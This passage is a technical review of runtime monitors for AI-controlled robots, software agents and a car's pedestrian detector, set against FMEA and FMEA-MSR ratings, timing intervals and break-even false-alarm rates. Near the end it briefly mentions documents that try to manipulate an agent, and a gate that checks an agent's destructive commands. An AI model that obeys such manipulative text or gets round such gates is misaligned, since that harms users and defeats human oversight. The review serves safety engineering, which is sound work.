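Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *CheckVLA*, using a simulated kitchen robot, that reactions other than an emergency stop are less reliable. A *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, controls the robot. The model plans 50 movements at a time, enough for five seconds, and receives no new images until the robot has finished them. If a cup slips out of the gripper after one second, the robot spends the next four moving as if it still held the cup.

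The monitor predicts how the images should change if the planned movements work, and raises an alarm if the real images differ too much. The model then replaces the remaining movements. Planning the new movements takes about 0.3 s, during which the robot continues with the old ones.

Liu and colleagues define the *irreversibility time* as the earliest time after which none of the repairs they tested can make the task succeed. An alarm is timely if it comes after the disturbance begins and the new movements can start before the irreversibility time. A better repair method could move this deadline, but not the fault tolerant time interval, which is defined for the case where no safety mechanism acts.

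The team disturbed 1,080 runs, for example by pushing an object or the robot's base. The monitor raised a timely alarm in 77.9% of the disturbed runs that would have failed, and a needless alarm in 4.8% of undisturbed, successful runs. But a single repair rescued only 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, and it caused failure in 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. If the 77.9% and the 16.9% cover roughly the same failures, only about one timely alarm in five led to a rescue. Repeated repairs helped more, and the full system completed 47.6% of the disturbed tasks, compared with 28.6% without monitoring or repair.

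The team also varied the planning delay while keeping the alarms the same:

| Planning delay | Tasks completed with repair | Tasks completed if the robot waits for its next regular plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 55.8% | 34.0% |
| 0.3 s | 47.6% | 34.0% |
| 0.5 s | 42.0% | 34.0% |
| 1.0 s | 31.4% | 34.0% |

With a delay of one second, reacting to the alarm was worse than ignoring it until the next regular plan.

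Severe disturbances were easier to detect but harder to repair. From light to heavy disturbances, the share of timely alarms rose from 71.2% to 82.0%, while the share of recoverable runs fell from 90.4% to 42.1%. These shares probably have different denominators, since an alarm can be timely only if a repair is still possible. A team that tests its monitor mainly on severe failures may therefore measure a high detection rate but still prevent few of those failures.

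Reviewers independently sorted 140 of the remaining failures by cause. Missed or late alarms accounted for 31.4%. In another 23.6%, the situation was physically beyond repair before new movements could start. In 14.3%, a correct alarm could not help because the model misunderstood the task or chose the wrong movements.

### The recoverability horizon

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) examined the whole course of a failure, not only the moment of the alarm. They let two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, control a simulated robot arm in 1,562 attempts at manipulation tasks, 262 of which failed. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every eight or ten steps, and replayed 128,340 branches from these saved states.

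In some branches the robot continued. In others it first ran a scripted recovery, in which it paused, lowered the arm and opened the gripper if necessary, pulled back and tried again. Small random changes to the arm's movements made the branches differ, so an attempt that had originally failed could succeed on replay.

The *recoverability horizon* is the latest saved point from which at least one available reaction still has the required chance, here 50%, of succeeding within the attempt's 220-step limit. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so when the team ran 16 branches from a point, at least ten had to succeed for it to count as recoverable. A failure with no recoverable point has no horizon.

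In one of the two main settings, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 attempts:

| Available reaction | Failures with a recoverable point | Median horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 14 of 66 | step 44 |
| Scripted recovery | 33 of 66 | step 64 |
| Either one | 34 of 66 | step 64 |

Adding the scripted recovery more than doubled the number of recoverable failures without changing the monitor. But 32 failures had no recoverable point with either reaction, so even a perfect monitor could have given a good chance of recovery in only about half the cases.

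The script did not always help. With π0.5, 25 of 55 failures had a recoverable point under each reaction, but the median horizon was earlier with the script, at step 70 instead of 90. With a deliberately weakened OpenVLA-OFT, the script reduced recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. This may be partly because the script uses up 20 to 30 steps of the attempt.

When the robot continued, every real monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a horizon. This is weaker evidence against the monitors than it seems, because random alarms were also late in about 73% of the recoverable failures with OpenVLA-OFT. The horizon often comes early (the median is step 44, a fifth of the way through an attempt), so a monitor can have better timing than chance and still be late in most cases.

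### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

An alarm can also make the robot abandon the attempt, reset the scene and start again. To decide whether this is worthwhile, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assigned a penalty of 1 to each reset and set the penalty for time so that a typical successful attempt received 0.1. A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the remaining time. A false alarm ends an attempt that would have succeeded.

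The *break-even false-alarm rate* is the share of successful attempts that the monitor may interrupt before it costs more than it saves. With some of the paper's terms grouped together, it is:

f* = p / (1 − p) × C × s / k

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, C is the share of failures that set off an alarm, s is the average saving per detected failure, and k is the average cost of a false alarm.

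One monitor raises an alarm when the arm has barely moved for some time. In the setting with 66 failures in 481 attempts, p was 13.7%, and the monitor detected 87.9% of the failures. Its alarms came at step 133 on average, which saved 87 of the 220 steps, worth 0.09 resets. A false alarm cost one reset plus 0.30 for completing the task afterwards, minus 0.06 for the time saved by stopping, or 1.24 in total. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 detected failures:

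f* = 0.137 / 0.863 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 = 1.01%

The team had set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but on new attempts the rate was 7.25%. That was about seven times the break-even rate, above which false alarms waste more time than the monitor saves. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would save the time of about 11 resets by detecting 121 failures and lose the time of about 78 resets to 63 false alarms. With π0.5, the same monitor had a break-even rate of 0.45% and an actual rate of 7.04%. Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would have a break-even rate of only about 2 to 3.3%, depending on the setting.

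The team evaluated the real monitors in 15 combinations of monitor and test set. On five standard measures of detection and timing, the monitors passed 61 of 75 checks, but none of the 15 combinations passed when judged by loss compared with never intervening. Many of the checks use related measures and overlapping data, so they aren't independent evidence.

Part of the disagreement arises because all 262 failures ran until the 220-step limit, while successful attempts ended sooner, so counting steps alone separates the two perfectly. A common measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5. The monitor for a stalled arm had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole attempts but only 0.637 over their early parts.

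Monitoring reduced costs in some tests where failures were common. One monitor, which reads OpenVLA-OFT's internal values, had a lower cost than never intervening in three of six tests with weakened versions of the model, with the largest saving where 34% of attempts failed. Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset reduced the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to show a saving in the two main settings.

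The team assumed the penalties rather than measuring them in a workplace. In the main OpenVLA-OFT setting, using the monitor for a stalled arm still incurred a higher total penalty than never intervening when the team varied the penalty for a typical successful attempt from 0.05 to 0.5 resets. All the experiments ran in simulation, where a failure meant that the robot ran out of time, without damage or injury, so catching a failure could save only time.

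### Agents that fail because of the intervention

A needless reset wastes an attempt, and a milder intervention can also turn a success into a failure. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict whether a software agent would fail at its task. The model's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks held out from training. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's text. The table shows the better result of these two methods, with and without adjusting the predicted probabilities.

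| Tasks | Agent | Success without intervention | Best success with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several sources | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Questions that need several sources | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| Questions that need several sources | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| Simulated household tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Simulated household tasks | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
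| Simulated household tasks | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple balance:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In this formula, p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successful tasks that it disrupts. The intervention helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a trial with 50 household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. These values put the threshold at 82%, and the formula predicted a gain of about 4.7 percentage points. The gain in the full test was smaller, at 2.8 points. If an agent with the same r and d failed only half of its tasks, the intervention would lower its success rate by 22 points.

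Better prediction could add little, because even a perfect predictor would rescue only the share r of failing tasks. It would not disrupt any tasks that would have succeeded. On the questions, the team estimated that perfect prediction would gain about 4 to 8 points, and that running each task twice and always choosing the better result would gain about 7 to 11.

A more basic limitation of risk scores is that they predict what happens if the agent continues, not whether intervening would improve the outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that two agents can be equally likely to fail even though one can recover from an error far more easily. Opening the wrong file, for instance, may be easy to reverse.

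In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed household tasks to the same point and tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting. At points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. A rule that always hands over when the risk is high is therefore wrong about half the time.

The team scored decisions by *regret*, the value lost compared with the best available action. A success was worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, with small deductions for steps and handovers. Adjusting one confidence score to match the observed success rates reduced its average error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret unchanged. The adjustment did not change which cases ranked as riskier. Training the same kind of predictor to predict the value of handing over, instead of failure, reduced regret from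 0.51 to 0.09.

Zhang and colleagues ran a live test on 300 new tasks, with a stronger language model as the expert that could take over. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks and achieved 37% success, while one trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% and achieved 45% success. They can't tell how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from quitting at better times. In their offline tests, the gains on two collections of reasoning questions were small.

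For programming agents, how much an alarm helps depends on what the restart preserves. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) set a monitor to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded, so that it could catch more of the failing ones. The agent solved 66.6% of its tasks without the monitor and 66.8% when each alarm led to a restart from scratch. With the same alarms, it solved 71.8% when the new attempt could inspect and reuse the old one's code changes.

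Each restart received a new computing budget, whereas in *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) the old and new attempts shared one budget, with no code carried over. Its analysis of 147,002 recorded runs found that, under this shared budget, continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting in 216 of 224 configurations. The predictors in the study could be used to identify difficult tasks, but not to identify early on which attempts at the same task would succeed. An alarm that only identifies difficult tasks gives no reason to expect a new attempt to do better.

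### When a missed failure costs far more than a needless stop

No monitor did better than never intervening, but this result depends on failures doing little damage, so it does not carry over to safety functions. Suppose each failure in the robot example also caused damage equivalent to 20 resets, and the alarms prevented this damage in only a fifth of failures. The loss from a false alarm would then rise from 1.24 resets to about 4.4, because the new attempt could also fail and cause damage. Even so, the highest tolerable false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 15%, and a monitor with a rate of 7.25% would be worth using.

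The structure of the calculation does carry over, with one change. A late alarm still saved the robot some time, but an alarm after the last safe moment to brake no longer prevents the collision. The formula for a safety function should therefore use effective coverage, E, instead of the share of failures detected:

f* = p / (1 − p) × E × L / K

L is the harm from a dangerous failure and K the harm from a needless stop. This simple version counts no benefit from alarms that only make a collision less severe. If the pedestrian detector fails dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000 and effective coverage is 0.68, the break-even rate depends on how much worse the failure is:

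| L / K | Break-even false-alarm rate per encounter |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 6.8% |
| 10,000 | 68% |

Dangerous failures are much rarer here than in the robot experiments, which offsets much of the effect of their greater harm. Ghost braking can also kill, so K may not be small. If one needless emergency stop in 1,000 causes a crash as serious as hitting a pedestrian, L / K cannot be more than 1,000, even if the other 999 stops do no harm.

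The break-even rate is only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. At 6.8%, a car that meets ten pedestrians a day would brake needlessly about twice every three days, and many drivers would switch the system off. Engineers also have to use the false-alarm rate measured on new data. In the experiments of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, the monitor that reads OpenVLA-OFT's internal values had a target rate of 5% but reached 26.5% on new tasks.

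## Entering both kinds of control in one analysis

The design FMEA has ratings for the tests run on a pedestrian detector before release, but not for the monitor that checks the detector on the road. The 2019 handbook from AIAG and VDA provides a supplemental *FMEA for monitoring and system response* (FMEA-MSR) for such monitors. SAE International's 2021 standard includes a version of it. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), which also covers AI models, describes design FMEA as failure prevention and FMEA-MSR as error control while customers use the product.

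### Frequency, monitoring and the milder effect

FMEA-MSR keeps the severity rating but replaces occurrence with frequency (F) and detection with monitoring (M). According to Proqual, a Polish training company, F describes how often a problem arises over the vehicle's intended service life. M describes whether the vehicle or the driver notices it, and what happens then. ReliaSoft's *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response (FMEA-MSR)* adds a separate severity rating for the effect that remains after the system has responded.

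| | Design FMEA | FMEA-MSR |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the effect is | Severity (S) | Severity (S), with and without the response |
| How often the cause arises | Occurrence (O), estimated before release | Frequency (F), in customer operation |
| What catches the failure | Tests before release (D) | Monitoring and response on the road (M) |

*FMEA application to ensure cybersecurity of technical products* (Bregalda, 2023) explains that when a component detects an error, the response starts a new event with a milder effect than the original fault. For example, missing a pedestrian causes a collision, with a severity of 10. If a monitor triggers the brakes in time, the effect is a sudden stop, with an illustrative severity of 5 when nobody is close behind. The *hybrid failure net*, a diagram of causes and effects, includes both outcomes because the monitor will not always work.

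Ansys, whose software supports the method, notes that the Action Priority uses the severity of the milder effect in the corner case of M = 1. For any worse M, it uses the severity of the collision. At M = 2 the car still hits some pedestrians, and M already accounts for the monitor, so lowering the severity would count the monitor's benefit twice. Errors of a learned detector cannot reach M = 1, since supporting a claim of even 99% coverage requires about 300 dangerous errors, all of them caught. A missed pedestrian therefore keeps its severity of 10, however good the monitor is.

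According to Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs*, a design without monitoring or response components doesn't need FMEA-MSR. That is reasonable for a bracket, but for a pedestrian detector the lack of a monitor may be the most important finding. Relyence, a software company, suggests considering FMEA-MSR when a failure mode's Action Priority stays High after the team has acted on it, as it often will for a missed pedestrian.

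VDA points out that FMEA-MSR does not make malfunctions less frequent and covers only operating states that the team knows and has defined. Design FMEA also misses unknown or undefined states, a limitation that VDA considers especially serious for software. For example, a team that never thought of fog would leave it out of both analyses.

### What the monitoring rating requires

The M rating covers the response as well as the alarm. *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response of Electronic Power Steering* (Chiyedu Rajasimha, Arjun and Gowdra Chandrashekhar, 2022) therefore uses FMEA-MSR to gather evidence about the actuators as well as the diagnostics. For the pedestrian detector, the evidence would have to include the brakes.

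The handbook requires a team to determine the fault handling time interval (FHTI) and the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) before it assigns M. In the corrections reproduced by the Japanese Standards Association, M is 10, "Not Effective", if there is no monitoring, or if monitoring and response do not happen within the FTTI. M is 5 if the system or the driver can respond to the detected failure within the FTTI in very many operating conditions. The best rating, M = 1, is labeled "Reliable".

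The first printing confused the two intervals. It assigned M = 10 when monitoring and response did not happen within the FHTI, but every system meets that limit because the FHTI is the system's own handling time. In the Japanese translation, the text for M = 5 contained no time limit. Anyone who rates monitors with an uncorrected copy may therefore give a good M to an alarm that comes too late.

The time limit makes M depend on the driving situation. With a pedestrian 40 m ahead, the camera monitor that needs 0.9 s is fast enough at 50 km/h but slightly too late at 70 km/h. Its M at 70 km/h is therefore 10, even if it detects every miss. A single M for all speeds would hide this difference, so the team needs either a separate row for each speed range or a lower speed limit for the function.

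False alarms don't affect the M rating. A monitor that braked for every shadow could still get an excellent rating, because it would also brake for every pedestrian the model missed. "Monitor triggers the brakes without a reason" therefore needs its own row as a failure mode, with its own severity and frequency.

The handbook refers to an annex in the hardware part of ISO 26262 for the effectiveness of monitoring. But even for hardware, coverage depends partly on judgement. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in FMEDA Safety Metrics*, Armato, Kehl and Fischer (2026) warn that the usual metrics depend on estimates of diagnostic coverage and of how failures divide among failure modes. These estimates often rely on experts, and nobody calculates how uncertain they are. An M for model errors has even less basis, because no table lists a monitor's coverage of missed pedestrians.

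### Five failure modes of the pedestrian detector

The table is an incomplete analysis, meant as an illustration. It assumes a car with a camera and a radar, travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road. If a pedestrian is 40 m ahead, the car must begin full braking within 2.0 s.

| Failure mode | Control before release | Control in operation | Time available | Reaction | Rating each control may improve |
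|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flip in weight memory | Fault injection, to find flips that make boxes disappear | Error-correcting code and regular checksum | 2.0 s if a pedestrian is already ahead | Repair the bit or reload the weights; brake on radar alone meanwhile | Injection: D; code and checksum: M |
| Missed wheelchair users | Staged crossings with wheelchair users | Radar check for any object in the car's path | 2.0 s | Emergency braking | Crossings: D; radar check: M |
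| Fog outside the operating conditions | Tests in increasingly dense fog | Visibility estimate | Seconds at the edge of a fog bank, minutes if fog thickens slowly | Slow down and tell the driver that the function is limited | Tests: D; visibility estimate: M |
| Slowly dirtying lens | Tests with more and more dirt on the lens | Check for a lasting loss of contrast | Hours or days before misses become common | Wash the lens; if that fails, limit the speed and warn the driver | Tests: D; contrast check: M |
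| Frozen camera frames | Long bench runs that look for repeated frames | Counter in each image | 2.0 s if a pedestrian is already ahead | Brake on radar alone and warn the driver | Bench runs: D; counter: M |

None of these tests improves O or F by itself. Those ratings improve only if the team makes the failure rarer, for example by retraining the network or fitting a lens washer that runs every morning.

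The times for fog and dirt are longer because the monitor can react to the condition before the detector misses anyone. Once the detector misses a pedestrian 40 m ahead, the car has 2.0 s in these cases too.

One monitor can protect against several failure modes. Texas Instruments (2022) notes that this is common for diagnostics in chips, and that the system builder should decide how often to run them, based on limits such as the FTTI. The team still has to rate M separately for each failure mode, because the radar check, for example, may work well for a metal wheelchair but badly for a small child.

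#### Missed wheelchair users

Suppose the existing test measures average accuracy on a large collection of images that contains only five independent encounters with wheelchair users. If the detector fails dangerously in 2% of such encounters, the test has only about a 10% chance of revealing the weakness, so the team assigns a detection rating (D) of 9. The team then stages 300 independent crossings with wheelchair users, which raises the chance to 99.8% and improves D to 4. Both ratings are illustrative.

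The tests produce six misses. The team adds pictures of wheelchair users to the training data, retrains the network and tests it on 2,000 new encounters, where it misses ten people. The estimated failure rate is now 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.9%. This result can justify better O and F ratings, but D stays at 4.

The network will still miss some wheelchair users, and the camera output doesn't show when this happens. The radar check only needs to detect an object in the car's path, not recognise a wheelchair. Suppose this check reacts within 0.9 s and has an effective coverage of 0.68. M = 7 might be a fair illustrative rating. M = 5 would be too generous, since the check leaves almost a third of the failures unresolved.

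#### Frozen camera frames

A frozen camera can keep delivering the same image. The detector then works correctly on an old image, and if that image shows an empty road, the detector outputs an empty list even after someone steps into the lane.

Suppose a fault in the camera software causes a freeze once in 100 hours of driving. A bench run of 300 hours has a 95% chance of revealing it. If engineers find and correct the fault, both O and F improve. If they miss it, a fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, will have about 1,000 freezes a day.

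On the road, the system can check when images arrive. Texas Instruments (2023) recommends monitoring periodic events because an event at the wrong time points to a fault. This detects a camera that stops sending images, but it misses a frozen camera that keeps sending its old image on schedule every tenth of a second. The image sensor should therefore write a counter into every new image, because a counter added by a later component may keep increasing while the picture stays the same. Comparing the pixels of successive images also works, since random sensor noise makes even two images of a motionless scene slightly different.

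Suppose the check raises an alarm after three repeated images, which takes 0.3 s. Switching to the radar takes 0.1 s, and building up brake pressure takes another 0.3 s. The total of 0.7 s is within the 0.84 s the car has even at 70 km/h. If radar braking works in very many operating conditions, an illustrative M of 5 is defensible.

If the car only warns the driver, preparing the warning takes 0.1 s, and the driver's 1.5 s response replaces the switch to radar. The total is 2.2 s, which is too long at 50 km/h, so M is 10 even though the alarm is just as fast. The driver would have more time if the camera froze long before the pedestrian appeared, but the FTTI is a minimum, so the rating has to be based on the worst case within the stated conditions.

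### Why D is not a factor in the rate of harm

The rate at which dangerous failures remain without a safe outcome is:

H = λ × (1 − E)

λ is the rate of dangerous failures in the released product and E is the effective coverage. Not every such failure injures someone, since the driver may still brake. The formula also leaves out harm from false alarms, which engineers have to add separately.

D does not appear in the formula. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 wheelchair users a day:

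| What the team does | Illustrative D | Dangerous failures per day | E | Failures per day without a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures average accuracy only | 9 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Stages crossings but releases the detector unchanged | 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Stages crossings and retrains the detector | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Measures average accuracy only but adds the radar check | 9 | 20 | 0.68 | 6.4 |
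| Stages crossings, retrains and adds the radar check | 4 | 5 | 0.68 | 1.6 |

The staged crossings improve D from 9 to 4, but they protect people only once the team uses the result to retrain the network, restrict the operating conditions, add a monitor or cancel the release. The last row holds only if retraining leaves E unchanged, which the team would have to check.

The indirect effect of testing can also be written as a formula. If d is the probability that the tests reveal a weakness and r is the share of its failures that the repair then removes, the expected failure rate after release is:

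λ = λ₀ × (1 − d × r)

λ₀ is the rate without any repair. In the example, r is 0.75, because retraining reduces the failure rate from 2% to 0.5%. With a d of 0.998 from the staged crossings, the expected rate is about 0.5%. With a d of 0.1 from the general test, it is about 1.85%, even if the team follows up every miss. If the company repairs nothing, r is zero and the rate stays at 2% for any d.

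D is still useful during development, when the team has to decide where to test next, because a poor D shows where a weakness could go unnoticed. But using D to estimate the risk on the road is misleading.

Monitoring is particularly valuable for failure modes that nobody has listed. The entry "misses a pedestrian for a reason not listed above" keeps its D of 9 or 10, but a radar check reacts to any object in the car's path, whatever the cause of the miss, so M for the same entry may be much better than 10.

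### Controls in the wrong place

A common mistake is to enter a runtime monitor as a detection control in the design FMEA. A team might list "radar check" as the control for "misses wheelchair users" and improve D from 9 to 3 without staging a test crossing. The better D can lower the Action Priority and make the missing test look unnecessary. The mistake is easy to make because a monitor can earn a good score on some other scales. Accendo Reliability's *Example of In-service Detection Scale* (2018), for example, gives continuous automatic monitoring a 3.

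Teams can also count one control twice. Suppose bit flips would damage the network's weights at 100 FIT (100 per billion hours), and an error-correcting code repairs 99% of them. The team can treat the code as prevention and base F on the remaining 1 FIT, or it can base F on all 100 FIT and credit the code in M. If it bases F on 1 FIT and also credits the code in M, the analysis implies 0.01 FIT, which is a hundred times too low.

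The same happens when a team multiplies the miss rates of two monitors that share a camera, since both may miss the same pedestrian. However, a team can legitimately credit one test in both D and O if the detector has passed it.

A test of the monitor does not measure its coverage in operation. Engineers might replay old images on a test bench 1,000 times, with the counter check raising an alarm every time. This is strong evidence that the check catches freezes of that kind. But on the road, some freezes may leave the counter running, and the bench test does not measure how common those are. Staged failures support an M rating only if they resemble the failures that customers will meet, in roughly the same proportions.

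The most serious mistake is to credit an alarm that triggers no reaction. If the software only records a missed pedestrian in a log file, effective coverage is zero and M is 10, even if the monitor detects every miss. A label such as "monitor: 95% detection" in the table makes this easy to overlook. Separate entries for the reaction and its total time would expose the gap, because the team would have to leave them empty.

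### Failures of the monitor itself

Bregalda assigns errors in the monitoring procedure to the design FMEA, not FMEA-MSR. The design FMEA therefore needs a row such as "counter check does not raise an alarm when frames freeze", with its own causes, tests and detection rating (D).

A monitor that has stopped working usually looks the same as one with no failure to detect. The driver may go for years without an alarm either way, and notices the difference only when the detector also fails. Before release, engineers can deliberately create that failure and check that the alarm, the switch to radar and the brakes all work. The 1,000 frozen sequences on the test bench are part of this testing and provide evidence for the D rating of the monitor's own failure modes.

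Eclipse S-CORE's *FMEA (Failure Modes and Effects Analysis)* gives an example from an open-source software platform for cars. Its Health Monitor checks whether other programs run as they should. If the monitor's background task gets stuck, its regular messages stop, and a separate program, the Launch Daemon, detects this and starts a safety reaction. If a bit flip corrupts the monitor's internal data, the monitor may miss the failure of a program it watches. The company that integrates the software also has to ensure that the task gets enough processor time.

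The Launch Daemon shows that runtime checks can cover some failures of a monitor. But the daemon can fail too, and so can any program added to watch it. The chain of monitors therefore has to end in a component simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly before release.

PTC, a software company, separates the share of failures that a monitor can detect from the monitor's own availability in its calculations. Suppose a monitor detects 90% of failures when it works, and breaks once in ten years on average. If a garage tests it once a year, a broken monitor goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the monitor is out of action about 5% of the time and detection falls from 90% to about 85.5%. If the car tests the monitor every morning, the loss is negligible.

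This assumes that the monitor and the detector fail independently. A voltage drop that disabled both would leave the car with no alarm to signal that the detector had failed.

### From field alarms to the next release

An alarm can protect the people present and also help engineers improve the design. *Application of automotive safety design methodologies to the development of Euro 7* (Kmieć, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes both uses for exhaust monitoring under the European proposals of the time. If one car exceeds the emission limit, its software warns the owner, who has to get the car repaired. If many cars report the same problem, the design is not robust enough and the manufacturer has to improve it.

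The car with the pedestrian detector could likewise save the images whenever the radar check brakes for an object that the detector has not reported. Annotators might later find that 30 of these images show people on mobility scooters. The team would then add this failure mode to the design FMEA, use some of the images for retraining and design new tests for the next version. The radar check improves M for the current version and can lead to a better D and O for the next.

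The recordings are a biased sample because they contain only failures that set off an alarm. Suppose the detector misses 100 people in fog and 100 in unusual costumes, and the monitor catches 90 of the fog failures but 10 of the costume failures. In the recordings, fog would look nine times as important as costumes, although both cause the same number of misses. Retraining the network mainly on these images would leave mostly failures that the monitor can't catch. To avoid this, the team also has to label a random sample of drives without an alarm.

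Counts of field events need a measure of exposure, such as distance driven. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* analyses 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode:

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in the rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% |
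| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate. Its events varied so much from month to month that the 2% decline could be chance. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI were too large to be chance. The paper recommends that a company in Waymo's position keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. These figures don't measure dangerous failures, because a car can behave dangerously without leaving autonomous mode.

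### Signals and controls in the AI-FMEA proposal

The same paper proposes an *AI-FMEA* for systems ranging from image classifiers to groups of software agents. Its table lists 12 failure modes, with typical causes, "detection signals" and "engineering controls" for each. The table gives no ratings for severity, occurrence, detection, frequency or monitoring.

The table doesn't separate detection before release from detection in operation:

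| Failure mode | Detection signal in the proposal | Where engineers can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to small changes | Large change in the output after rewording a request | Mainly in tests, where they control the wording |
| Overconfidence | Wrong answers with high confidence | In tests, or later in operation once labels arrive |
| Drift | Change in the network's internal representation of its inputs | In operation, by comparison with earlier data |
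| Unsafe actions | Attempt to issue a destructive command | In tests and in operation |

The proposal also mixes design-time and runtime controls. It lists two controls against web pages and documents that try to manipulate an agent: red teaming, in which testers attack the system themselves, and sandboxing, which restricts what the agent can reach while it runs. Red teaming before release could improve D, while a sandbox limits the damage in operation.

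Elsewhere the paper does treat testing before deployment and monitoring in the field as separate stages, and it uses field failures to guide repairs. One measure it suggests, the share of unsafe actions that the system intercepts before they have an external effect, is close to effective coverage.

Without ratings, the mixed columns do little harm, and the table works well as a checklist. But a company that added a D column would have to decide whether a runtime signal counts towards it. It would avoid this problem by splitting the signals and controls by stage and adding the time available and the reaction. For unsafe actions, testers could try to provoke destructive commands before release, which may improve D. In operation, an independent gate would check each command before it runs and, if it seems unsafe, refuse it or ask a person, which may improve M.
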